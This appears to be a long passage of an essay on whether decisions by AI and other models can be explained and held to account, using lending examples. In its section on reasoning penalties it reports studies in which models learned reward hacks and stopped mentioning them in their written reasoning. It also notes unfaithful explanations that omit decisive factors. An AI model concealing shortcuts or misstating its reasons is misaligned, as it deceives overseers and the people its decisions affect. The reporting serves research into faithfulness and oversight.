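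But a text can influence a decision and still mislead its reader. In the loan case, the sentences about debt may well have led Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse, but the applicant would not learn from them that a sentence about religion could change how the model treated the same debt.

Their second argument is that a model which omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

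1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the hint from a Stanford professor, this chance came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B after 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the formatting code or consisted of black squares beside the right answers, extra attempts hardly helped any of the models. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many explanations that left out the professor were merely incomplete.

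This is a generous standard. If p were the same for every question, a model that mentioned the professor 13% of the time would reach 90% after 16 attempts. An applicant normally gets one explanation, which would omit the decisive factor 87% of the time. Lack of space is also a doubtful explanation for the larger models' omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

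An explanation that omits the factor that decided the outcome is unfaithful in the sense that matters to the applicant. It is fair to call an explanation "incomplete" if it names the main factors and leaves out minor ones. Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger point when they warn developers against rewarding models just for mentioning hints, since a model could learn to mention them without reporting more accurately what influenced it.

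Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise a different problem with these tests. Language models sometimes change their answers because of trivial edits, such as a missing comma. If deleting a comma turns an approval into a refusal, a strictly faithful explanation would have to cite the comma. Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues partly avoid the problem of trivial edits by requiring a factor to push decisions in the same direction across many files.

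Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to check. A loan officer can check the claim "she already owes more than she can repay" against the applicant's file, regardless of what caused the model's decision. The explanation is therefore useful as a possible justification, but it does not protect against a model that produces equally good arguments for refusing some applicants and approving others just like them.

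### Supplying what was missing

An applicant who learns that her file lacks proof of income will send the proof and expect a different answer. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried the equivalent on six small open models. Each model chose among several films or people based on short profiles, then named an option it had ruled out and the fact missing from that option's profile.

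In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice, and neither did adding the date of death to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned. In this case, the stated reason seems to have been a real one. (The added date was false, but the model had only complained that the profile lacked one.)

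The results were mixed. In one group of three models, cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. A second group showed no reliable difference. The clearest effect in the study was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than when he added it to another one. This effect has nothing to do with stated reasons, so some of the apparent success may come from drawing attention to a runner-up.

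About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the "missing" fact was already in the profile. A bank could catch these errors by checking each stated reason against the file before sending it.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can introspect. They argue that a model produces its explanation in the same way as its prediction and has no separate information about how it made the prediction. If so, another capable model that saw the same file and decision should be able to explain the decision equally well.

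Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than the outside model's explanations in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of the advantage might come from a model's private reasoning, which the outside model couldn't read. But the Gemma models, which don't write any private reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

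However, the advantage is small, since the outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain in each family. So most of the value of a self-explanation seems to come from knowledge that any good model has about which facts tend to matter in such cases. People may explain their own choices similarly.

In 2025, Lindsey tested introspection more directly at Anthropic. He added the direction that represents a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting. The model couldn't have got the answer from the prompt, so this is good evidence that it has some, though unreliable, access to its own activations.

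The text a model reads can also distort its reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7. One available tool supposedly cleared the model's internal state and relieved strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

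After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one case, Grok's description of its state went from "persistent" to "calm determination". A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on every model. In a further experiment, Szeider told the models to ignore the soothing language and report only on their progress, but the effect persisted in two of the four.

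A rating of strain isn't a reason for a decision. Szeider also acknowledges that the tool's description might have changed a real internal state, which the models reported correctly. Either way, the ratings didn't track progress on the task, because there was none. If stated reasons are as easily swayed as these ratings, a bank that tells its model "we judge applicants on their finances alone" may get explanations that cite only finances, whatever drove the decisions.

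### Rewarding models for naming the right factor

Developers could try to train models to give faithful explanations, but nobody has a collection of correct explanations to train on. The factors that influence a decision may differ between models, and may change as training alters a model's weights.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues get around this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) by running the basic test during training. They insert a word or phrase into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, when asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, the model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions "secretly" when the word changed its answer, or omits it when the word made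 no difference, and 0 otherwise.

They measure success by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose that in 100 cases the results were:

| | Word changed the answer | Word made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions it | 40 | 10 |
| Explanation omits it | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

Tests with hints usually cover only the left-hand column. A model could get a perfect score there by mentioning every word in the prompt, but it would score zero on this measure.

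Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664 for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The correlation also reached 0.691 on a set of questions the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers looked for signs that the models were cheating, for example by copying large parts of the question into their explanations, and found none.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this well, but still mostly failed to mention such words when they explained their answers. A model can therefore identify an influence and still leave it out of its explanation, so better introspection alone wouldn't guarantee better explanations.

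The training also didn't carry over well to other kinds of influence. After learning from random inserted words, Llama became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model with random words. This is a serious limit for lending, because a bank could train its model to disclose the effect of factors it knows how to insert, such as religion, and the model might still fail to disclose the effect of one nobody had thought of.

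Ordinary post-training may already help a little. When Mayne and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training, the gain from its explanations stayed flat or fell during pretraining and rose during post-training.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make explanations less faithful. During training, models sometimes find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that reasons in writing often mentions the hack, which makes it easy to spot. Developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks.

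Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

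If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell slightly, from 89 to 80, so someone who relied on that reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it involves only one small run. It also agrees with a deliberate experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025, in which a model under similar pressure learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

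Even when training doesn't penalise a model's reasoning, however, that reasoning may omit how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted flaws in the grading and didn't penalise their reasoning. The models learned to exploit the flaws more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The reward that Cheah and colleagues used depends on whether the factor changed the answer, whereas Google's accidental penalty only discouraged the model from admitting a shortcut. A bank with good intentions could make Google's mistake by penalising its model whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's race. The mentions would probably become rarer, but to find out whether race still affected the decisions, the bank would have to change the race recorded in the applicants' files and run them again.

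## Would a simpler model or a human judge be easier to hold to account?

A bank that uses a neural network may have to rerun thousands of altered files to find out whether race affects its decisions. It could avoid much of this work by choosing a model that its staff can read or by handing the decisions back to loan officers. Researchers have measured some of the advantages and disadvantages of each choice.

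### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared the candidate methods in 1997, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened to the most accurate one.

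The most accurate method was a neural network. On one set of patients, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Another program learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, the doctors the team asked thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, so hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A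 hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their death rate.

The records were accurate, but they showed how patients fared with the usual treatment, and the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they set it aside because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had received aggressive treatment too, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone knowing.

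The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but asthma has only one weight in a weighted sum, so a researcher could change it from negative to zero or positive. A readable model learns errors from its examples just as a network does, and it is safer only because people can find and remove them.

They also have to look for them. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It is called an additive model, and it replaces each weight with a curve:

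risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Doctors can look at each curve as a graph. The total gives a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. Being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, so a patient with both has a score of about −0.85, or a 30% chance of dying. If asthma subtracted 0.25, the estimate would drop to 25%, and a doctor could see that the asthma term caused the drop.

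This model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The original network had beaten logistic regression on the same data by about 0.02, so the additive model closed most of the gap. It also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received early and aggressive care. The original researchers had missed these two patterns, even though they had insisted on a readable model because they feared patterns of this kind.

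Larger models are harder to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model had more than 4,000 terms. Few people would read them all, so Caruana and colleagues listed the six that raised each patient's score the most. That list is incomplete, but it comes from the model's own calculation, so readers don't have to trust a separate explanation method.

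### Three rules beside COMPAS

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models from the start. She argues that post hoc explanations can't match a black box perfectly, and that if they are right in 90% of cases, a person who receives one can't tell whether it is among the other 10%.

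Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets it beside a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
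3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The pooled guesses of people they recruited online were also right about 67% of the time. Matching COMPAS is therefore not very hard, so it doesn't show that short lists can match the best networks.

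The list also requires fewer entries, so clerks have fewer chances to make typing errors. Rudin reports that errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes changed bail decisions. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance.

A published formula might also have settled part of a public dispute. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, but nobody outside the company can check this. She adds that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably read it if the company released it, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than the use of a neural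 network.

The rule list also has problems, though some are easier to see. It treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19 with the same record, and anyone who reads the first line can object to that. A less visible problem is that it predicts arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, that difference affects both the label and the count of prior offences. Reading the four lines would not reveal this, because it depends on how the police behave.

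### Many models fit equally well

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. Take the lowest error that any model achieves on some data, and collect every model that comes close:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + a small margin

The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If many varied models fit the records well, as two rules fit the seven kinds of borrower but differed on the eighth, at least one of the models is probably readable. Rudin presents this as a theory to test. Even a large set could contain only complicated models, which seems likely for face recognition.

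Having so many good models also makes explanations less informative. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs? (2020)* compares three additive models trained on the COMPAS records. They are similarly accurate, but their graphs show very different patterns among the same defendants. Each graph accurately describes its own model, but, as with the lender's programs that relied on salary or on rent, none establishes why people are arrested again.

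Rudin sees an advantage here, because experts can pick the good model they find most sensible. But choosing between two equally accurate models can change who is refused, so somebody has to justify the choice. Models with few inputs may also work less well for some people. The same 2020 paper found that additive models with few inputs often made larger errors on minority classes than models with more.

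### What readability costs on tables of data

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, particularly on tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files. Her best evidence for lenders is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the contest's data.

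Several newer comparisons support her view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated mainly additive models, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data (2026)* compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a descendant of Caruana's additive model, had the highest average AUC at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. EBM's lead was clearer on the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages work out to about 0.908 for EBM and XGBoost and 0.909 for LightGBM, which is practically a tie.

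*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening (2026)* compared models that screen for heart disease. EBM scored 0.8430, an ordinary neural network scored 0.8432, and TabICL, a network that other researchers had pretrained for work on tables, scored 0.8440. These differences are well inside the margin of 0.005 that the study set in advance. EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

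Newer pretrained networks have changed the picture. Their developers train them on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A lender then supplies its past records along with each new application, and the network predicts the outcome without any further training. *TabAbax (2026)*, a report on one such network, reproduces a public leaderboard from October 2026 that ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets:

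| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | new pretrained network | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM | many small trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| TabICL | older pretrained network | 1,303 | 19% |
| EBM | readable curves | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | one weighted sum | 988 | 34% |

Elo ratings come from chess. The chance that method A beats method B on a dataset is

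1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

so EBM should beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2% of datasets. Ratings count wins and ignore their size, which the last column measures. On average, the best method for each dataset had about 21% less error than EBM. If EBM fell 0.15 short of a perfect AUC, for example, the best method would fall about 0.12 short.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The heart study compared EBM with TabICL, which is only slightly ahead of it on the leaderboard, and the other studies compared it mostly with tree programs, which are not far ahead either. The pretrained networks of 2026 are far ahead of EBM, TabICL and the tree programs, so Rudin's claim was closer to the truth when she made it than it is now.

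A bank can't learn from an average over 51 datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans, and the loss may still be almost zero. Rudin proposed that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate a readable model would be on the same task, which would show the difference case by case. The bank might have to try several readable models. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for yes/no predictions. They also couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which model would do best.

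### Pictures and text

Photographs don't come with meaningful variables as tables do, so a readable image model has to create some. A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds first scores a photograph for concepts people understand, such as "curved beak", then predicts the species from those scores alone. In principle, an expert can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see the answer change.

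Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, checked whether this works on the standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Popular models of this kind name the right species more than 70% of the time. But when the researchers trained classifiers on people's notes about which concepts each photograph showed, the best was right only 37.5% of the time. The notes contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the models were evidently getting information from somewhere else.

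When the researchers let each concept score depend only on a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of it had come from the rest of the picture. Even then, some models scored concepts about the wings and tail using the head. A high score for "curved beak" may therefore mean only that the bird looks like a species whose beak is curved. The score is a plausible explanation that may not be faithful, even though people chose this model for its readability.

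Some models ignore their concepts altogether. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and a model still recognised 100 kinds of object with over 85% accuracy. In many recent designs, both steps are plain weighted sums. If W₁ turns the image's values x into concept scores and W₂ turns those into an answer, then

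answer = W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

which is a single weighted sum of x, so the concepts in the middle make no difference. Tapli and colleagues fix the problem by adding a bend, as in an ordinary network. They also report that models which really depend on their concepts are often less accurate than unrestricted ones, though training them to imitate an unrestricted model narrows the gap.

For text, the most serious attempt comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The part of a sparse model that performed a simple task was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

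One such task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could draw the whole mechanism with nine connections. One value detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it was, and a later step copies the kind to the end. Even so, a researcher needed about a day to interpret each mechanism.

Making the models sparser made them easier to understand but worse at predicting text. The team thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. According to the November review *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, training them takes much more computation, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. By comparison, Delphi had 11 billion weights in 2021.

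An employer who wants a program to read résumés therefore has no readable option nearly as capable as a chatbot. It could use a language model to turn each résumé into a short table and then apply a readable rule to the table, but the language model might fill in the table differently depending on the applicant's name.

### A defence of unreadable programs

The writer Chris Santos-Lang has defended neural networks and evolved programs against the preference for transparent and predictable ones. He argues that the norms of any age must be free to change. He adds that people have never been fully transparent or predictable, and that this has helped make them less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers.

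The sparse language models partly support the point about hackers. Gao and colleagues found that one model determined how to close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. A fraudster who could read a bank's rules might find their weak points in the same way.

But the same trick also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, even though nobody had read their mechanisms. People are hard to hack in large numbers mainly because they differ from one another, while every copy of a network is identical. A bank that wants this kind of protection needs variety among its decision-makers rather than opacity. Rudin adds that publishing a score does little harm if it measures the right thing, because people would "game" a good credit score by paying their debts.

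The argument from changing norms is no stronger. A network trained on old decisions keeps applying the old norms until someone retrains it, whereas a legislature can amend a written rule as soon as it has the votes. A network might pick up a change in people's judgments before anyone has put it into words, but only if its training examples are recent.

### People who sincerely give the wrong reason

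Loan officers can say why they turned someone down, which seems to give them a clear advantage over a network. Psychologists have tested stated reasons like these in much the same way as researchers now test language models' explanations.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave a pair's position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position had mattered, almost all said it hadn't.

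The last pair these shoppers handled may really have seemed softer to them, in which case "it felt softer" was a true but incomplete explanation. Critics of the tests on language models raise the same objection.

Nisbett also ran an experiment with Nancy Bellows that more closely resembles hiring. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and rated her on several qualities. The file varied in details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students were mostly wrong about how these details had affected their ratings, except for their ratings of her intelligence. People who had never seen the file gave almost the same answers when they guessed how such details would affect someone. The students seem to have relied on common beliefs about what influences people, much as language models seem to when they explain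 themselves.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting suspicions they voiced later. One man said he had made his choice because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

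This "choice blindness" also affects moral opinions. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

The experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons for their choices, so an officer's honesty doesn't guarantee that her explanation gives her real reasons. However, choosing stockings or photographs matters less than deciding on a mortgage, and an officer who works through a written checklist may know her reasons much better than these participants did.

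### What employers do with names

If people can't reliably report a bias, researchers have to measure it from their decisions. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Keita and colleagues report that distinctively black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Employers replied to roughly a quarter of the applications, so this is a reduction of about 8%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost.

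Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time.

The gaps in model audits are often similar in size, but in recent models they have mostly favoured black names. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because the studies measured different things. Kline and colleagues measured replies from real companies about real vacancies, averaged over many recruiters and any software they used, while the audits measured a model's answers to a researcher's prompt, and the gap depended on what else the prompt said. A 2-point gap also means more when a quarter of applicants succeed than when most do.

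The experiments also differ in how useful they are to an applicant who wants to know whether one employer is biased. In an experiment with 83,000 applications, chance would produce an error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of 2.1 points can be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 applications, the error would be about 2.7 points, and the same gap could not. Few employers will receive enough test applications to measure a bias of this size. Repeating the test on one recruiter wouldn't work either, because she would notice the same résumé arriving 200 times under two names.

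### Is it a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed and wanted to achieve, and nobody asks her to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think a program's decisions should be explained in the same way, and that demanding an account of its internal workings asks for more than is necessary or even helpful.

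The experiments on human explanations support the first part of this argument, but the second part is weaker. A judge's reasons help other people predict her decisions because they have similar minds and know roughly what someone with her beliefs would do next. A program can use a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way, as in the bird models, where "curved beak" depends on things no birdwatcher would count as a beak. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have accordingly defended a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations. Still, humans and programs differ only in degree here, since language models' explanations did help observers predict their decisions in similar cases.

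In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein go further than Zerilli and argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A court trying to establish why a manager rejected someone has to rely on testimony, and the manager may not know the reason. Investigators can examine which outcome a program learned to predict, which inputs it received and how its developers trained it. They can also change an applicant's race or address and run the program again. The researchers who traced the hospital program's bias did much of this.

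This advantage depends on investigators having access to the program and its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues say the law would have to make companies keep both and let investigators use them. Without such access, critics and defenders of COMPAS are still guessing at its formula. Even with access, investigators have to think of the right factor to change.

Defenders of human judges reply that you can argue with a person. An applicant can tell a loan officer that the missed payment on file was the bank's mistake, and the officer can see why that matters and reconsider. A chatbot can also respond to objections, but it may give up a right answer just to agree with the user. The officer's account of her original decision may be partly invented, but her willingness to consider a new reason is still valuable, because it gives the applicant a better-justified decision even if the officer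 doesn't fully know why she made the first one.

A person can also suffer consequences. An officer who expects to lose her job over unfair refusals has a motive to be careful that no program has in the same sense.

The last reply is that one program can repeat the same mistake at many banks. Suppose each of ten banks wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten would refuse a given good applicant would be one in ten billion. If all ten rented the same program and it gave the same answer every time, the chance would be one in ten. Cases like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's applicant, whom every bank refuses, would then be common. Real loan officers share many prejudices, so their mistakes are far from independent, but those mistakes are unlikely to match as closely as the mistakes of ten copies of one program.

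A higher standard for programs is therefore reasonable, because one mistake in a program can affect everyone who applies. Inspecting a program is also more worthwhile, because correcting the mistake once corrects it for every applicant, whereas changing how the employers studied by Kline and colleagues hire would mean persuading recruiters one at a time. The usual reason for the higher standard, that people deserve more trust because they know why they decide as they do, is a poor one.

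## Who answers for a decision that nobody can explain?

When a program rejects a loan application, the applicant has no loan officer to hold accountable, so she has to look for a person or company behind the program. Some philosophers worry that if the program learned its own rule, nobody may be accountable for the decision.

### How a gap could open

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), defends this worry roughly as follows:

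1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to its user by telling her how the machine will behave. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to her house, she is responsible. If it explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine takes its behaviour from examples and experience, so its maker can't fully predict what it will do and can't tell the user either.
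4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over the machine's actions, and blaming either would be unjust.
5. People won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. The number of harms for which nobody is responsible will therefore grow.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't tell it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the mistake came from experience the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias doesn't count such errors as defects, because a machine that learns by trial and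 error has to make some.

The argument applies better to the elevator than to the mortgage program. A bank can stop training its program before using it, then test the same program that will decide on applications. Matthias replies that people can only infer from a network's behaviour what it has learned, but inference from tests is still knowledge. A bank that never checked whether an applicant's address changed the outcome can't plead ignorance, because it could have found out.

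Matthias also concludes too quickly that nobody is responsible for a particular error because nobody can foresee it. If a company sells ladders knowing that one in a hundred will break, it can't foresee who will fall, but most people would still blame it. Matthias rejects such statistical knowledge as an answer because it doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will work. Yet he concedes in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. This concession applies widely, since for most programs somebody decided that the expected errors were acceptable.

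### Four kinds of gap

"Responsible" can mean several things, and a program may threaten only some of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
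| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

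Matthias wrote about the gap in culpability, which is one of several gaps in responsibility. The gaps have different causes, so closing one can leave another open. Suppose a bank manager skips the usual tests and buys a program that marks people down for their address. She deserves blame, so there is no gap in culpability, but she still may not be able to tell an applicant why the program refused him. If a government agency buys a small decision tree from a company that keeps it secret, the public can't question it, even though the tree is readable.

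Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be hard to blame any one of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder for each person to foresee the result.

They criticise people who expect a single technical or legal fix. A better explanation method doesn't give engineers a reason to care about applicants, and a law that makes the bank pay compensation doesn't help anyone understand why it refused an applicant. They propose designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only sketch how this would work, and their distinction between the gaps is more useful than their remedy.

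### Too many people to question

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks Matthias has the problem backwards. When an AI system causes harm, far too many people are responsible.

Kiener's argument starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find the driver callous if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the child's parents an answer even though he is blameless. He argues that, in general, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability. It is "strict" because it doesn't require fault, but it is a duty to give an account, not to pay or accept punishment.

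Many people meet both conditions when an AI system is involved. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds a car up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. It took both the software and the tyres to cause the crash. Carol and Dan must each answer for it, and neither can avoid this by blaming the other. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but doesn't remove it. Testers, regulators and designers may have this duty too.

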